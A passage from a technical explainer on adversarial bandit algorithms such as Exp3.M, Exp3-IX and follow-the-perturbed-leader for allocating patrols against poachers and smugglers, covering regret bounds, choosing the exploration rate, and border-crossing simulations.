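For the upper limit, take one round. Exp3.M multiplies each uncapped weight by exp(z), where z = kγx̂ᵢ/K. The minimum coverage keeps z at or below 1, so exp(z) ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z². Rearranging the coverage formula also shows that an uncapped location's share of W is at most pᵢ/(k(1 − γ)). The factor pᵢ cancels the division in the estimate, because pᵢx̂ᵢ equals the reward xᵢ at a checked location and 0 elsewhere. Adding up the growth over all rounds, and using ln(1 + y) ≤ y, gives

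ln(W/K) ≤ γR/(K(1 − γ)) + (e − 2)kγ²X̂/(K²(1 − γ)).

Here W is the final sum, K is its starting value, R is the defender's total reward from uncapped locations, and X̂ is the sum of all estimates at all locations.

The lower limit uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the average of several positive numbers is at least their geometric mean. For weights of 1 and 9, the average is 5 and the geometric mean is 3. The k weights of the best set therefore sum to at least k times their geometric mean. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, and each log weight is kγ/K times the location's estimated reward in the rounds when it was uncapped. Writing Ĝ for the sum of those estimates over the best set,

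ln(W/K) ≥ ln(k/K) + γĜ/K.

Putting the two limits together and multiplying by K/γ gives

Ĝ − (K/γ) ln(K/k) ≤ R/(1 − γ) + (e − 2)kγX̂/(K(1 − γ)).

Both sides of the inequality still omit the rewards at capped locations. No fixed set can earn more than the defender at a capped location, so the inequality remains true when we add the best set's capped rewards to the left side and the defender's capped rewards, divided by 1 − γ, to the right.

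The last step takes averages. The estimates are unbiased, so the left side becomes G − (K/γ) ln(K/k), and X̂ becomes the true total at all K locations. The best k locations hold at least k/K of that total, so the total is at most KG/k. Multiplying through by 1 − γ and rearranging gives the theorem.

Exploration contributes at most γG to the regret, and noise in the estimates contributes at most (e − 2)γG. The remaining term in the bound, (K/γ) ln(K/k), comes from starting with equal weights. In the example with one attack per round, the three terms are 137, 98 and 235.

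### From rounds to days and minutes

The bound grows as √T, so the bound on regret per round shrinks as 1/√T. The table uses the same example of 20 locations, four patrols and one attack per round, with a separate γ for each run length.

| Rounds | γ | Regret bound | Bound per round | At one round a day | At one round a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 221 | 0.291 | 221 | 1.00 | 7 months | 3.7 hours |
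| 1,000 | 0.137 | 470 | 0.47 | 2.7 years | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 1,487 | 0.15 | 27 years | 7 days |
| 88,500 | 0.015 | 4,425 | 0.05 | 242 years | 61 days |

For the first 221 rounds, the regret bound is at least as large as the number of attacks, so it guarantees nothing. The defender needs about 88,500 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.05 per round, or an average of one missed catch every 20 rounds compared with the best fixed set. An automated scanner can complete that many rounds in two months, but a ranger team never will.

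The number of attacks matters more than the number of rounds, because a round without an attack adds nothing to G. If an attack comes only once every ten days, the first 221 attacks take six years. Monitoring fewer locations reduces the number of rounds needed, which is proportional to K ln(K/k). Merging the 20 locations into ten lowers it from 88,500 to about 25,200, but this is only practical if a patrol can still search the larger areas properly.

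The bound covers the worst possible sequence of attacks, and many sequences are much easier. If every attack hits the same location and γ = 0.137, that location reaches full coverage in about 73 rounds, and the regret over 1,000 rounds is about 36. If the attacks divide evenly among four locations, each weight grows a quarter as fast and the regret is roughly 310. Both regret figures ignore chance differences between the weights. A defender with a few hundred rounds may therefore gain a good deal from Exp3.M, depending on how the attackers behave.

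### Limits on every algorithm

A loose proof can make a good algorithm look bad. Lower bounds help here, because they show how much regret no algorithm can avoid. Uchiya and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some way of generating the rewards causes an expected regret of at least

(1/5)·((K − k)/K)²·√(KT),

or (K − k)kT/(8K) if that is smaller. For 20 locations, four patrols and 1,000 rounds, the result is about 18.

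The construction chooses k good locations at random. In every round, each good location has a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and each other location with probability 1/2. In the example ε is about 0.013, so a good location has a reward of 1 in 51.3% of rounds. Four patrols make 4,000 checks in 1,000 rounds, or 200 per location if they spread them evenly. The average of 200 such results has a standard deviation of 0.035, nearly three times ε, so no algorithm can reliably tell which locations are good in that time. About ten locations have a reward of 1 in each round of this construction, so 18 should be compared with 941, rather than with the 470 for one attack per round.

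The 2010 lower bound is also weak because it doesn't grow with the number of patrols, k, while the upper bound grows as √k. Audibert and colleagues obtained a lower bound of order √(kKT), but only for the hardest rule about which sets of locations the defender may choose. One such rule confines each patrol to its own sector of K/k locations. This creates k separate problems, each with regret of order √(TK/k), for a total of order √(kKT). The argument doesn't cover a defender who may send patrols anywhere.

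Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *TopRank*, a paper on ranking search results, proved the missing case. If the defender may choose any k locations, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

√(kKT)/(16√2)

on some problem. The result requires K to be a multiple of k, at least eight locations per patrol, and T to be at least as large as both k and K/k. The example has only five locations per patrol and falls outside these conditions.

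Their construction divides the locations into k blocks and makes one location in each slightly better than the rest. Because the patrols may concentrate in one block, the proof counts regret in two ways, as missed visits to the better locations and as wasted visits to the others. It then changes one block at a time and measures how much evidence the patrols could have collected about that block. The 2010 proof changes all k good locations together, which overstates how much the defender can learn and weakens the lower bound by a factor of √k.

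For small teams, the 2010 bound is still larger than the 2018 bound. With 32 locations, four patrols and 1,000 rounds, the 2010 bound is 27 and the 2018 bound is 16. The 2018 bound becomes larger only at somewhere between 13 and 21 patrols, depending on the number of locations. It matters because its growth rate shows that Exp3.M is within a factor of √(ln(K/k)) of the best possible rate.

Some algorithms remove this last factor, but their bounds can still be larger. Audibert and colleagues prove a bound of 2√(2kKT) for one version of their algorithm OSMD and √(2kKT ln(K/k)) for another, which matches the bound for COMB-EXP-1. The first bound has the better growth rate, but in the example it is 800 and the second is 507. The first is smaller only above about 55 locations per patrol.

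After a bad result at a rarely checked location, the version with the logarithm cuts that location's coverage much more than the other version does. Suppose the coverage p is 0.01 and the patrol finds nothing, so the estimated loss is 100. With the learning rate for 1,000 rounds, the exponential update in the version with the logarithm cuts the coverage to about 0.0008 before the projection. The other version adds the scaled loss to 1/√p, which rises from 10 to 14.5, and then converts back to a coverage of about 0.005, roughly half the original.

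Together, these results put the best achievable worst-case regret in the example between about 20 and 507. Although this range is wide, the growth rate is known.

### One run or the average of many

All the upper bounds so far apply to regret averaged over the defender's random draws. An average regret of 470 over 1,000 attacks could mean 470 in every run, or 411 in nine runs out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth, when the patrols miss every attacker the best set would have caught. Vural and colleagues warn that in Exp3 and existing algorithms for several patrols, including Exp3.M, the variance of the estimates can push regret in a single run up to the order of T^(3/4).

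A company that runs the algorithm separately at hundreds of sites can reasonably plan around expected regret, but a commander with one border gets a single run and needs a bound that holds with high probability, such as 95%. Choosing γ is not enough to provide that bound. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) explains that ordinary importance-weighted estimates fluctuate too much to prove one, so the algorithm has to modify them.

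Neu's algorithm for a single patrol, Exp3-IX, is the loss version of Exp3 with the implicit exploration mentioned earlier. It divides the observed loss by pᵢ + g, where g is a small constant. With 20 locations and 10,000 rounds, the recommended g is 0.0027. A loss of 1 then counts as 79 instead of 100 at a coverage of 0.01, and as 268 instead of 1,000 at a coverage of 0.001. The estimates are therefore too low on average, especially at neglected locations, so those locations look better than they are and the patrol returns to them.

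The constant also makes large overestimates very unlikely. Let D be the amount by which a location's total estimated loss exceeds its true total loss. Neu shows that the average of exp(2gD) is at most 1, so exp(2gD) exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. For all K locations together, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no estimated total exceeds the true total by more than ln(K/δ)/(2g). For δ = 0.05 in the example, this limit is about 1,095 over 10,000 rounds.

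From this, Neu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

For 20 locations, one patrol and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 3,540 at 95% confidence and 4,130 at 99%. The loss version of Exp3 has a bound of 1,095 on expected regret for the same run, so requiring 95% confidence more than triples the bound. At 1,000 rounds, the 95% bound is larger than the number of rounds and therefore guarantees nothing.

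For several patrols, the closest replacement for Exp3.M is Exp4.MP, a variant by Vural and colleagues that adds a bonus at locations with low coverage. With high probability, its regret grows as √(kKT), ignoring logarithmic factors, which improves on Neu's earlier high-probability bound by a factor of √k. Its running time is of order K log K, similar to Exp3.M's. Exp4.MP is the better choice for a defender who has only one run and must avoid a disastrous result, although its guarantee is informative only over long runs.

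High-probability bounds also depend on whether the attacker reacts to earlier rounds. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) completes the comparison for a single patrol. The best achievable regret grows as √(KT ln(1/δ)) if the attacker fixes all attacks in advance, and as √(KT ln(K/δ)) if the attacker reacts. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the extra ln K when δ is small and the run is long. For 20 locations and δ = 0.05, the second expression is 1.4 times the first. The paper's algorithm for several patrols uses only their combined total, so it suits defenders who don't get a separate report from each patrol.

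### Faster learning when attacks are random

Many attackers do not adapt to the defence. Smugglers may follow habit, and much hostile network traffic comes from automated programs that do not respond to what the defender does. If each location has a fixed average reward, algorithms designed for random rewards have regret that grows as ln T. Between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds, ln T grows by two thirds, while the √T in Exp3's regret bound grows tenfold.

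Exp3.M cannot match this with a fixed γ, because it never stops exploring. Suppose all attacks fall on the same four of 20 locations and the weights have already concentrated on those four. With γ = 0.137, the patrols spread 13.7% of their coverage evenly over all 20 locations, so four fifths of that share goes to locations that are never attacked. They therefore miss 11% of the attacks for as long as the run lasts.

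Zimmert, Luo and Wei (2019), in *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously*, give an algorithm that achieves both rates without knowing T or which kind of attacker it faces. In round t it chooses the coverage probabilities, summing to k, that make

Σ pᵢL̂ᵢ + √t·Σ [(1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) − √pᵢ]

as small as possible, where L̂ᵢ is the total estimated loss at location i. The first sum moves coverage towards locations with low losses, and the second keeps it from moving too fast. The term with √pᵢ matters most at rarely covered locations, where information is scarce. The logarithmic term matters most where coverage is close to 1 and the defender sees almost every result.

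If k is at most K/2, the regret grows as √(kKT) for adversarial rewards. For random rewards, it grows as the sum of (ln T)/Δᵢ over the locations outside the best set, plus a term that does not grow with T, where Δᵢ is the gap between the average rewards of the kth best location and location i. If the defender monitors more than half the locations, the adversarial rate is the same as if the defender saw every location.

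One proof covers both cases. It first shows that regret is at most a constant c times the sum of √(pᵢ/t) over all rounds and all locations outside the best set, plus smaller terms. When rewards are random, regret is also at least the sum of Δᵢpᵢ, because each check of a worse location adds its gap Δᵢ to the regret. Twice the upper bound minus the lower bound is therefore also an upper bound on regret. Apart from the smaller terms, it contains 2c√(pᵢ/t) − Δᵢpᵢ for each location and round, which is at most c²/(Δᵢt) for any pᵢ. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so each location contributes at most about (c²/Δᵢ) ln T to the bound.

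Zimmert and colleagues tested the new algorithm with ten locations, five checks per round and ten million rounds. They compared it with CombUCB and Thompson sampling, two algorithms built for random rewards. When rewards were random, Thompson sampling did best and the new algorithm was competitive with CombUCB. In a second test, the overall level of reward alternated between very low and very high in phases of growing length. CombUCB and Thompson sampling failed, with regret growing almost in proportion to T, while the new algorithm did well. This test was still fairly easy, because the same five locations stayed slightly better throughout. The comparison did not include Exp3.M.

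With 16 worse locations, gaps of 0.1 and every constant set to 1, the logarithmic bound, the sum of (ln T)/Δᵢ, falls below √(kKT) only after about 35,000 rounds. The actual constant in the proof is about 1,250, so the experiments are better evidence of practical benefit than the bound is.

Learning this fast also means rarely checking the locations that look bad. Suppose again that one attack per round falls among the same four of 20 locations, so the gap is 0.25. After 10,000 rounds, the formula above gives each of the other 16 locations a coverage of about 0.0007, or roughly one check every 1,500 rounds. Exp3.M with γ set for a run of that length would check each of them about once every 115 rounds. The saved checks are worthwhile for a scanner facing automated traffic, but in a park, a poacher might move into a neglected valley and go unnoticed, which exploration is meant to prevent.

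### Following the perturbed leader

The algorithm of Zimmert and colleagues has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, but *follow-the-perturbed-leader* algorithms don't. They multiply each location's total estimated loss by a learning rate, subtract a fresh random number, and check the k locations with the lowest results. The random numbers come from a distribution in which very large values are fairly common, so a location with a poor record still gets an occasional check. In the Pareto distribution with shape 2, for instance, one number in 100 exceeds 10.

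This procedure never computes the coverage probabilities pᵢ, but the defender needs 1/pᵢ to estimate losses. The defender can estimate 1/pᵢ by geometric resampling. After the patrols report, the computer repeats the random draw until it selects location i again, and uses the number of repeats as the estimate. A location with a coverage probability of 0.04 takes 25 repeats on average. The whole procedure takes time of order K² per round.

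Chen and Honda (2025), in *Note on Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader in Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problems*, proved that with Pareto-distributed random numbers the adversarial regret grows at the best possible rate, √(kKT). They also found an error in an earlier proof by Zhan and others, which wrongly treated two cases as alike. Chen and Honda's bound has explicit but large constants. With shape 2, 20 locations, four patrols and 1,000 rounds, it is about 4,000, the most the patrols could collect, while Exp3.M's bound is 941.

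In *A Further Efficient Algorithm with Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the best adversarial rate to another distribution, the Fréchet. They also proved that with shape 2 both distributions give logarithmic regret when rewards are random. The part of the regret bound that does not grow with T is of order k³K/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. With four patrols, 20 locations and a gap of 0.1, this is 12,800 before any constant factor, so the guarantee for random attacks also becomes useful only after a very long run.

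They also make the algorithm faster. The computer repeats only draws that meet a condition location i must satisfy to be selected, and corrects the count for the draws it skipped. This lowers the running time from K² to kK(log(K/k) + 1). For 57 boundary segments and five guards, that means about 1,300 steps instead of 3,200, still well above the 190 or so for Exp3.M. By comparison, the algorithm of Zimmert and colleagues usually needs only a few passes to solve its optimisation problem, though nobody has proved how many. Follow-the-perturbed-leader is therefore an option for automated systems with many locations and very long runs. Patrol planners would gain little, and would lose the list of coverage probabilities that shows them which places they are neglecting.

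### Protecting an existing patrol plan

Exp3.M's bound of 470 applies to any fixed plan, including the one a defender already uses. A defender who switches from a reasonable plan could therefore lose hundreds of catches before the algorithm does better. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents DUET, a method that limits this loss. DUET first follows the old plan half the time and a learning algorithm the other half. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds a budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with less weight on the learner. If, according to the records, the old plan has fallen far enough behind the best fixed set, DUET doubles the learner's weight.

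Its expected shortfall against the old plan grows only as ln T. Its regret against the best fixed set still grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are adversarial, and as a power of ln T when they are random. These guarantees require the old plan to give every location some chance of being checked, and they weaken as the smallest chance approaches zero. A plan that always sends patrols to the same four places does not qualify unless the defender adds random checks elsewhere.

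## Setting the exploration rate

In Exp3.M, the exploration rate γ gives every location some chance of being checked, however small its weight. It also controls how much the weights change after a catch. A value that suits one purpose can be wrong for the other, and the formula for γ used in the regret bound does not account for how long a location can safely go unchecked.

### One number with two jobs

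The coverage formula gives each location a minimum coverage probability of kγ/K, and the update multiplies the weight of a checked location by exp(kγx̂ᵢ/K). With 20 locations and four patrols, even coverage means checking each location with probability 0.2. A catch worth 1 is then estimated as 1/0.2 = 5, which adds γ to the log weight. At γ = 0.1 the weight grows by 11%, and at γ = 0.7 it doubles. A defender who raises γ only to visit quiet places more often therefore also makes the weights react more strongly to single catches.

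Two parameters remove this link. Let η be the step size, so that each update adds ηx̂ᵢ to the log weight. Uchiya and colleagues in effect set η = kγ/K. Their proof needs ηx̂ᵢ to stay at or below 1, which holds for any η up to the floor. The defender can therefore raise the floor without enlarging the steps, but the proof fails if the steps grow and the floor doesn't. Repeating the proof with both parameters bounds the regret by

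γG + (e − 2)(K/k)ηG + (k/η) ln(K/k),

where G is again the total reward of the best fixed set. Only the first term contains γ, and the other two are smallest at η = k√(ln(K/k)/((e − 2)KG)).

Suppose the four patrols face one attack per round for 10,000 rounds, and the defender wants a floor of 0.05, which requires γ = 0.25. With η tied to the floor, the regret bound is about 4,420. Setting η = 0.013 instead lowers the bound to about 3,460 and reduces the amount a catch at even coverage adds to the log weight from 0.25 to 0.067. Both bounds are far above the 1,487 for the best γ, because a floor this high adds a lot of regret over a long run.

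The 1995 version of Exp3 already had two parameters, one for exploration and one for its response to rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use three in their version of Exp3.P, with γ setting the floor, η the step size and β the bonus for rarely checked locations. Their proof requires γ to be at least (1 + β)Kη. For 20 locations, one patrol and 10,000 rounds, their recommended γ is about 10% above this minimum. The floor keeps the reward estimates from growing too large and isn't meant to limit the time between checks.

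### How long a location can go unchecked

With 20 locations, four patrols and γ = 0.1, a location at the floor has coverage of 4 × 0.1/20 = 0.02. Patrols check it once every 50 rounds on average, but some gaps are much longer. The chance of no check in n rounds is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 148 rounds. If 16 locations are at the floor, about 286 rounds are enough for a 95% chance that patrols have checked all of them.

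Exploration costs most when all attacks fall on the four favoured locations, where the patrols miss a share γ(1 − k/K) of them.

| γ | Coverage floor | Average gap between checks | Rounds for a 95% chance of a check | Largest share of attacks missed through exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 rounds | about 298 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 rounds | about 148 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 rounds | about 58 | 20% |
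| 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 rounds | about 28 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 5 rounds | about 13 | 80% |

The last row is even coverage, so with four patrols, no choice of γ can guarantee shorter gaps between checks for every location. When attackers spread evenly, the last column is zero because a check is worth the same everywhere.

The delays in the table measure the time until a check, which may be much shorter than the time until a catch. A snare stays in place, so the next thorough search can find it, but a patrol can catch a smuggler only in the round when the smuggler is there. If smugglers use a neglected zone in one round out of ten and patrols check it with the floor probability of 0.02, a patrol catches them once every 500 rounds on average. A 95% chance of at least one catch takes about 1,500 rounds. Coverage recovers slowly after attacks move, and the first catch only starts that recovery.

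Random patrols also make it harder for smugglers to adapt. Predd, Willis and colleagues (2023), in *Using Pattern Analysis and Systematic Randomness to Allocate U.S. Border Security Resources*, examined how the US Border Patrol could combine predictions from past traffic with deliberate randomness, and they report higher interdiction rates for approaches that do so.

### The setting from theory

For 20 locations and four patrols, the formula for γ in the previous section gives 0.137 for 1,000 attacks and 0.043 for 10,000. The average time between patrols at a neglected location is about 37 rounds with the first value and 115 with the second. A defender who plans for a longer run therefore leaves neglected locations unpatrolled for longer, even if a hidden attack there does the same damage per day.

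The bound is not very sensitive to errors in the expected number of attacks. If γ is c times its best value, the bound grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2. A defender who expects 1,000 attacks and gets 250 will have set γ to half its best value, which makes the bound 25% higher. If γ is off by a factor of ten, the bound is about five times as large.

The formula minimises a proven bound on regret, but it may not minimise regret itself. For one patrol, eight zones and 10,000 rounds, it gives γ = 0.031, whereas the formula from the 1995 paper by Auer and colleagues gives 0.094. The older version sets a higher minimum probability for each zone and updates its weights in steps about half as large. The patrol problem is the same, but the older proof was looser and led to a different balance between minimum probability and step size.

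### When T or the number of attacks is unknown

Few defenders know how many rounds they will play. The simplest remedy is doubling, which runs the algorithm in blocks of one round, then two, four, eight and so on, restarting it for each block with γ chosen for that block's length. The blocks' bounds add up to at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41, times the bound for a known T. Doubling also works for Exp3.M without a new proof. However, each restart discards the learned weights, and in a run of 1,000 rounds the last restart comes after round 511. A longer first block avoids the early restarts.

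The alternative to doubling is a learning rate that falls over time. Sato and Ito compare the two for the loss version of Exp3 with one patrol. Setting ηₜ = √(ln K/(Kt)) in round t gives a regret bound of 2√(KT ln K), while doubling gives 4.83√(KT ln K). For four locations and 1,000 rounds, these bounds are 149 and 360. If the defender knew T in advance, the bound would be 105.

When the rate falls over time, the defender should store each location's total estimated loss L̂ᵢ and recompute every weight as exp(−ηₜL̂ᵢ) after each check, so that old and new losses get the same rate. If the defender instead multiplied the old weights by exp(−ηₜℓ̂ᵢ), a loss in the first round would permanently count ten times as much as one in round 100. For systems with very many locations, Sato and Ito suggest changing the rate only every K rounds, which preserves the learned history and adds only K√(ln K) to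 the bound, or about 5 in the example.

When a falling rate also lowers the floor, the gaps at neglected locations keep growing. The defender can let η fall but hold γ at the lowest value that keeps the gaps acceptable. Regret then eventually grows in proportion to the number of attacks, at a rate of at most γ per attack.

If the defender knows T but not how often attacks will come, it can guess the best location's total reward and revise the guess. Auer and colleagues' Exp3.1 algorithm does this for one patrol. It chooses γ for the current guess and keeps a running total of the estimated rewards at each location. When the highest total comes within K/γ of the guess, the algorithm doubles the guess and restarts Exp3, but keeps the running totals. The margin is K/γ because a single catch can add that much to an estimate. With eight zones, a guess of 1,000 and γ = 0.098 from the 2002 formula,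 Exp3 restarts when a total passes about 919. Because quiet weeks don't trigger restarts, this method suits a place where attacks are rare better than doubling by rounds does.

### Implicit exploration

Implicit exploration changes the estimates and leaves the coverage probabilities alone. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, a paper first presented in 2014, describe it as "merely pretending to explore". The defender draws locations in proportion to their weights, with no floor, and uses the estimate from Exp3-IX,

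ℓ̃ᵢ = ℓᵢ/(pᵢ + g),

whose average is ℓᵢpᵢ/(pᵢ + g). With g = 0.025, the estimate is 9% too low on average at a coverage of 0.25 and 71% too low at 0.01.

Neu recommends g = η/2. No estimate can exceed 1/g, so one check can then divide a weight by at most e², or about 7.4. In the earlier loss-version example, with η = 0.05, one empty check cut a probability of 0.01 to about 0.00007. With implicit exploration, the same check cuts it only to about 0.0024, or one check in about 410 rounds.

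Kocák and colleagues explain that the two methods reduce the variance of the estimates similarly but add bias in different places. A floor biases the draw by sending patrols to places the weights don't favour, while implicit exploration biases the estimates. A floor reduces reward in every round in which poor locations remain poor, and Neu argues that this is why algorithms with high-probability guarantees had performed badly even on simple problems. His own guarantee, described in the previous section, needs no floor. It also has a version for unknown T that uses a falling rate. For 20 locations, one patrol and 10,000 rounds, that version's 95% bound is about 5,000 instead of 3,540.

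Neu tested the method on ten locations over a million rounds, repeated 50 times. Eight locations had an average loss of 0.5 and the ninth 0.4. The tenth averaged 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so the algorithms had to switch to a location that had been the worst. He tried step sizes from a hundredth to a hundred times the theoretical value. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, which uses a floor, and handled the change more reliably than plain Exp3 across the range of settings.

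Neu also observed that his algorithms still drew every location roughly √T times, although nothing forced them to. In 1,000 rounds, that would be about 32 checks each. This doesn't limit the longest gap between checks, since most of them could come early in the run. Implicit exploration therefore suits a defender who cares about the total catch and wants to avoid a disastrous run. A defender who must visit every location within a certain time still needs a floor, which can be combined with implicit exploration. HERDS, the algorithm for posting guards against elephants, instead bases its exploration on observed damage.

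Kocák and colleagues designed the method for defenders who sometimes see more than the location they check. Suppose 20 zones lie in a row and a patrol can also see into the zones on either side. The defender divides by g plus the probability of observing a zone, instead of the probability of visiting it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret then grows with the square root of the largest number of zones that cannot see one another, which is 10 here instead of 20. The defender doesn't need to know what each patrol could have seen until the round is over, so the method still works if fog changes the view from day to day. An earlier algorithm, Exp3-DOM, needed this information before choosing a zone, to decide where to explore.

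### A simulated border with four kinds of crossers

Border simulations by Klíma and colleagues show how much the best γ depends on the attacker. Each run had eight zones, one patrol and 10,000 rounds, with ten people trying to cross in each round. The researchers measured the apprehension rate, the share of all crossers the patrol caught, and averaged it over 50 runs. A patrol that chooses zones uniformly at random catches one in eight, or 12.5%.

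The simulations used four kinds of attackers. The fixed random attacker draws a probability for each zone at the start and keeps it. The varying random attacker draws new probabilities every 2,000 rounds, without regard to the patrol. The adversarial attacker knows how often the patrol has visited each zone. It scores each zone by taking the zone's base value and subtracting the penalty for capture multiplied by the share of past patrols in that zone. After every round, it moves half of its crossing probability to the zone with the highest score. The fourth attacker follows the same rule, but its base values change every 2,000 rounds.

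| Attacker | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 20.05% | 19.47% | 16.77% | 15.13% | 12.53% |
| Random, varying | 15.33% | 15.11% | 14.54% | 13.74% | 12.51% |
| Adversarial, fixed values | 14.65% | 15.18% | 16.06% | 16.58% | 12.50% |
| Adversarial, varying values | 15.03% | 15.84% | 16.69% | 15.90% | 12.52% |

Against the fixed random attacker, the results follow almost directly from how much time the patrol spends exploring. The busiest zone attracts about 23% of crossers on average. A patrol that spends a share 1 − γ of its time there and spreads the rest evenly would catch about 22%, 20%, 18% and 16% at the first four settings, slightly more than Exp3 caught while it was still learning. The lowest γ tested performed best, which is consistent with the theory, but Klíma and colleagues did not test the theoretical value of about 0.03.

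The order reverses against the adversarial attacker with fixed values, and γ = 0.7 is the best of the settings tested. The theoretical value is more than twenty times smaller because it is chosen to limit regret against the best fixed zone for the crossings that occurred, not to influence where people cross. When coverage concentrates on a few zones, this attacker notices the accumulated visits and moves elsewhere, perhaps to a zone where coverage is close to the floor. The floor is 1.25% at γ = 0.1 and 8.75% at γ = 0.7.

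The larger steps probably help too. If the same zone stays best for four rounds, at least 94% of the crossing probability is there, and a patrol that visits it is likely to catch nine or ten people. At even coverage, a catch of nine raises the zone's weight by 9% when γ is 0.1 and by 88% when γ is 0.7, so the patrol is much more likely to return before the crossers leave. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the floor's effect because γ controls both. Varying γ and η independently would show whether the defender needs more exploration, faster learning or both.

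Klíma and colleagues chose γ = 0.7 for their later comparisons because it did best against the adversarial attacker. For a real defender, the best choice depends on how likely such an attacker is. Out of 100,000 crossers, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 gains 1,930 arrests against the adversarial attacker with fixed values but loses 4,920 against the fixed random one. If a defender could face only these two, 0.7 would be better than 0.1 only when the probability of the adversarial attacker was above about 72%. With γ = 0.3, Exp3 is within 1.4 percentage points of the best setting in every row, so it is the safest choice in the table for a defender who cannot tell which of the four attackers they face.

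### Why sliding-window UCB caught more

Klíma and colleagues also tested algorithms based on *upper confidence bounds* (UCB). Plain UCB visits the zone whose average reward plus a bonus is highest. The bonus is √(2 ln n/nⱼ), where n is the number of rounds so far and nⱼ is the number of visits to zone j. It grows while a zone goes unvisited, so the patrol eventually returns. Sliding-window UCB calculates the average and the bonus from only the last τ rounds and multiplies the bonus by a constant B.

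Plain UCB learned fastest against the fixed random attacker and had the highest overall rate. Against the adversarial attacker with fixed values, sliding-window UCB reached 28.98% with B = 20 and a window of 5,000 rounds, while Exp3's best was 16.58%. A likely reason is that the bonus is largest in zones with few recent visits, which are the zones this attacker prefers. A large B and a long window make the patrol choose zones in much the same way as the attacker.

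Sliding-window UCB's result depends heavily on its settings. With the same window but B = 0.5, it caught 12.68% of the adversarial attackers, barely more than chance. The setting that reached 28.98% caught 16.28% of the fixed random attackers. The best setting against those attackers, B = 1 with a window of 1,000, caught 23.08%. By contrast, Exp3's results against the adversarial attacker with fixed values varied by less than two percentage points for γ between 0.1 and 0.7.

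Sliding-window UCB also has no guarantee comparable to Exp3's. Its theory covers rewards whose distributions occasionally change abruptly. The algorithm is deterministic apart from ties, so smugglers who knew its settings and the patrol's past results could avoid every patrol. The simulated attacker knows only the visit counts and responds to them by one simple rule, without trying to predict the next patrol.

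The comparison also favours the tuned algorithms because Klíma and colleagues selected γ, B and τ on the adversarial attacker and then compared the algorithms against that same attacker. Sliding-window UCB had more to gain from this than Exp3 because they tried 30 combinations of settings for it and five for Exp3. Its 28.98% is good evidence that a defender can benefit from knowing how an attacker behaves, but a defender on a real border could expect the same rate only if attackers followed nearly the same rule. The group's later border study uses such knowledge more directly by starting the learner from an expert's estimate of the attacker.

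### Choosing γ for a patrol

A defender can start with the longest acceptable gap between checks. Suppose four ranger teams cover 20 areas, one area per team each day, and park managers want a 95% chance of checking any given area within 60 days. The minimum daily probability of checking each area must then be 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 0.049. Multiplying by K/k gives γ = 0.24, and exploration at that rate would cause the teams to miss at most about 19% of the attacks. If that is too many, the managers have to accept longer gaps or find more teams.

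Some requirements are impossible to meet with four teams, whatever the value of γ. For example, a 95% chance of a check within ten days needs a coverage of 0.26 in every area, or 5.2 teams for the 20 areas. Merging the areas into 15 would reduce the number needed to just under four, if a team can search the larger areas in a day.

The areas don't all need the same floor. If five contain most of the endangered animals, the park might give those a floor of 0.1 and the other 15 a floor of 0.02. These floors use 0.8 of the four teams, equivalent to γ = 0.2, whereas a floor of 0.1 everywhere would require γ = 0.5. The share of the weights that brings an area's coverage to 1 depends on its floor, so the program must calculate a separate cap for each area. The learning rate η should not exceed the lowest floor.

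Once the floor is set, the defender can choose the step size η using the formula for two parameters. For 1,000 expected attacks, the formula gives 0.042, just below the uniform floor of 0.049. If it gives a value above the floor, the defender should set η to the floor instead.

Simulation can then show whether these values work against plausible attackers. The four types above are a reasonable start, along with an attacker who knows the current coverage probabilities but not the draw. The attackers should also respond at different speeds, since Klíma and colleagues fixed that speed at one half. The test should cover a wide range of step sizes, like Neu's, and include the theoretical value. The defender can keep one or two attacker types out of the tuning and use them for a final check, to avoid choosing settings that suit only the attackers used for tuning. The defender should compare the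 worst shortfall across attackers and the spread between runs, because an average over 50 runs can hide a few very bad ones.

Once patrols begin, the most useful figure is the number of catches per check, counted separately for favoured locations and those near the floor. If the same four areas provide all the catches for months, γ is probably higher than catching poachers requires. With a floor of 0.049, the other 16 areas get about 78 checks in 100 days. If all 78 find nothing, the average catch rate there is probably below 4% per check, although one area could still be busy while the other 15 are quiet. The defender can then lower γ, but only as far as the longest acceptable gap between checks allows.

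Exploration is too low if checks at locations whose selection probability is near the floor find as much as checks at favoured locations, or more. Reports of damage from places that patrols have rarely visited are also a sign that it is too low. If coverage swings sharply after one or two catches, the step size η is too large, and the remedy is to lower it and leave the floor unchanged.

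## Attackers who watch the defender and adapt

The regret bound of Exp3.M also holds against reactive attackers, provided they act without seeing the current draw, but it is less informative. It compares Exp3.M with monitoring one fixed set of places against the attacks that occurred. If patrols had stayed in those places, reactive attackers would have gone elsewhere, as Klíma and colleagues' simulated smugglers did when patrols visited a zone too often.

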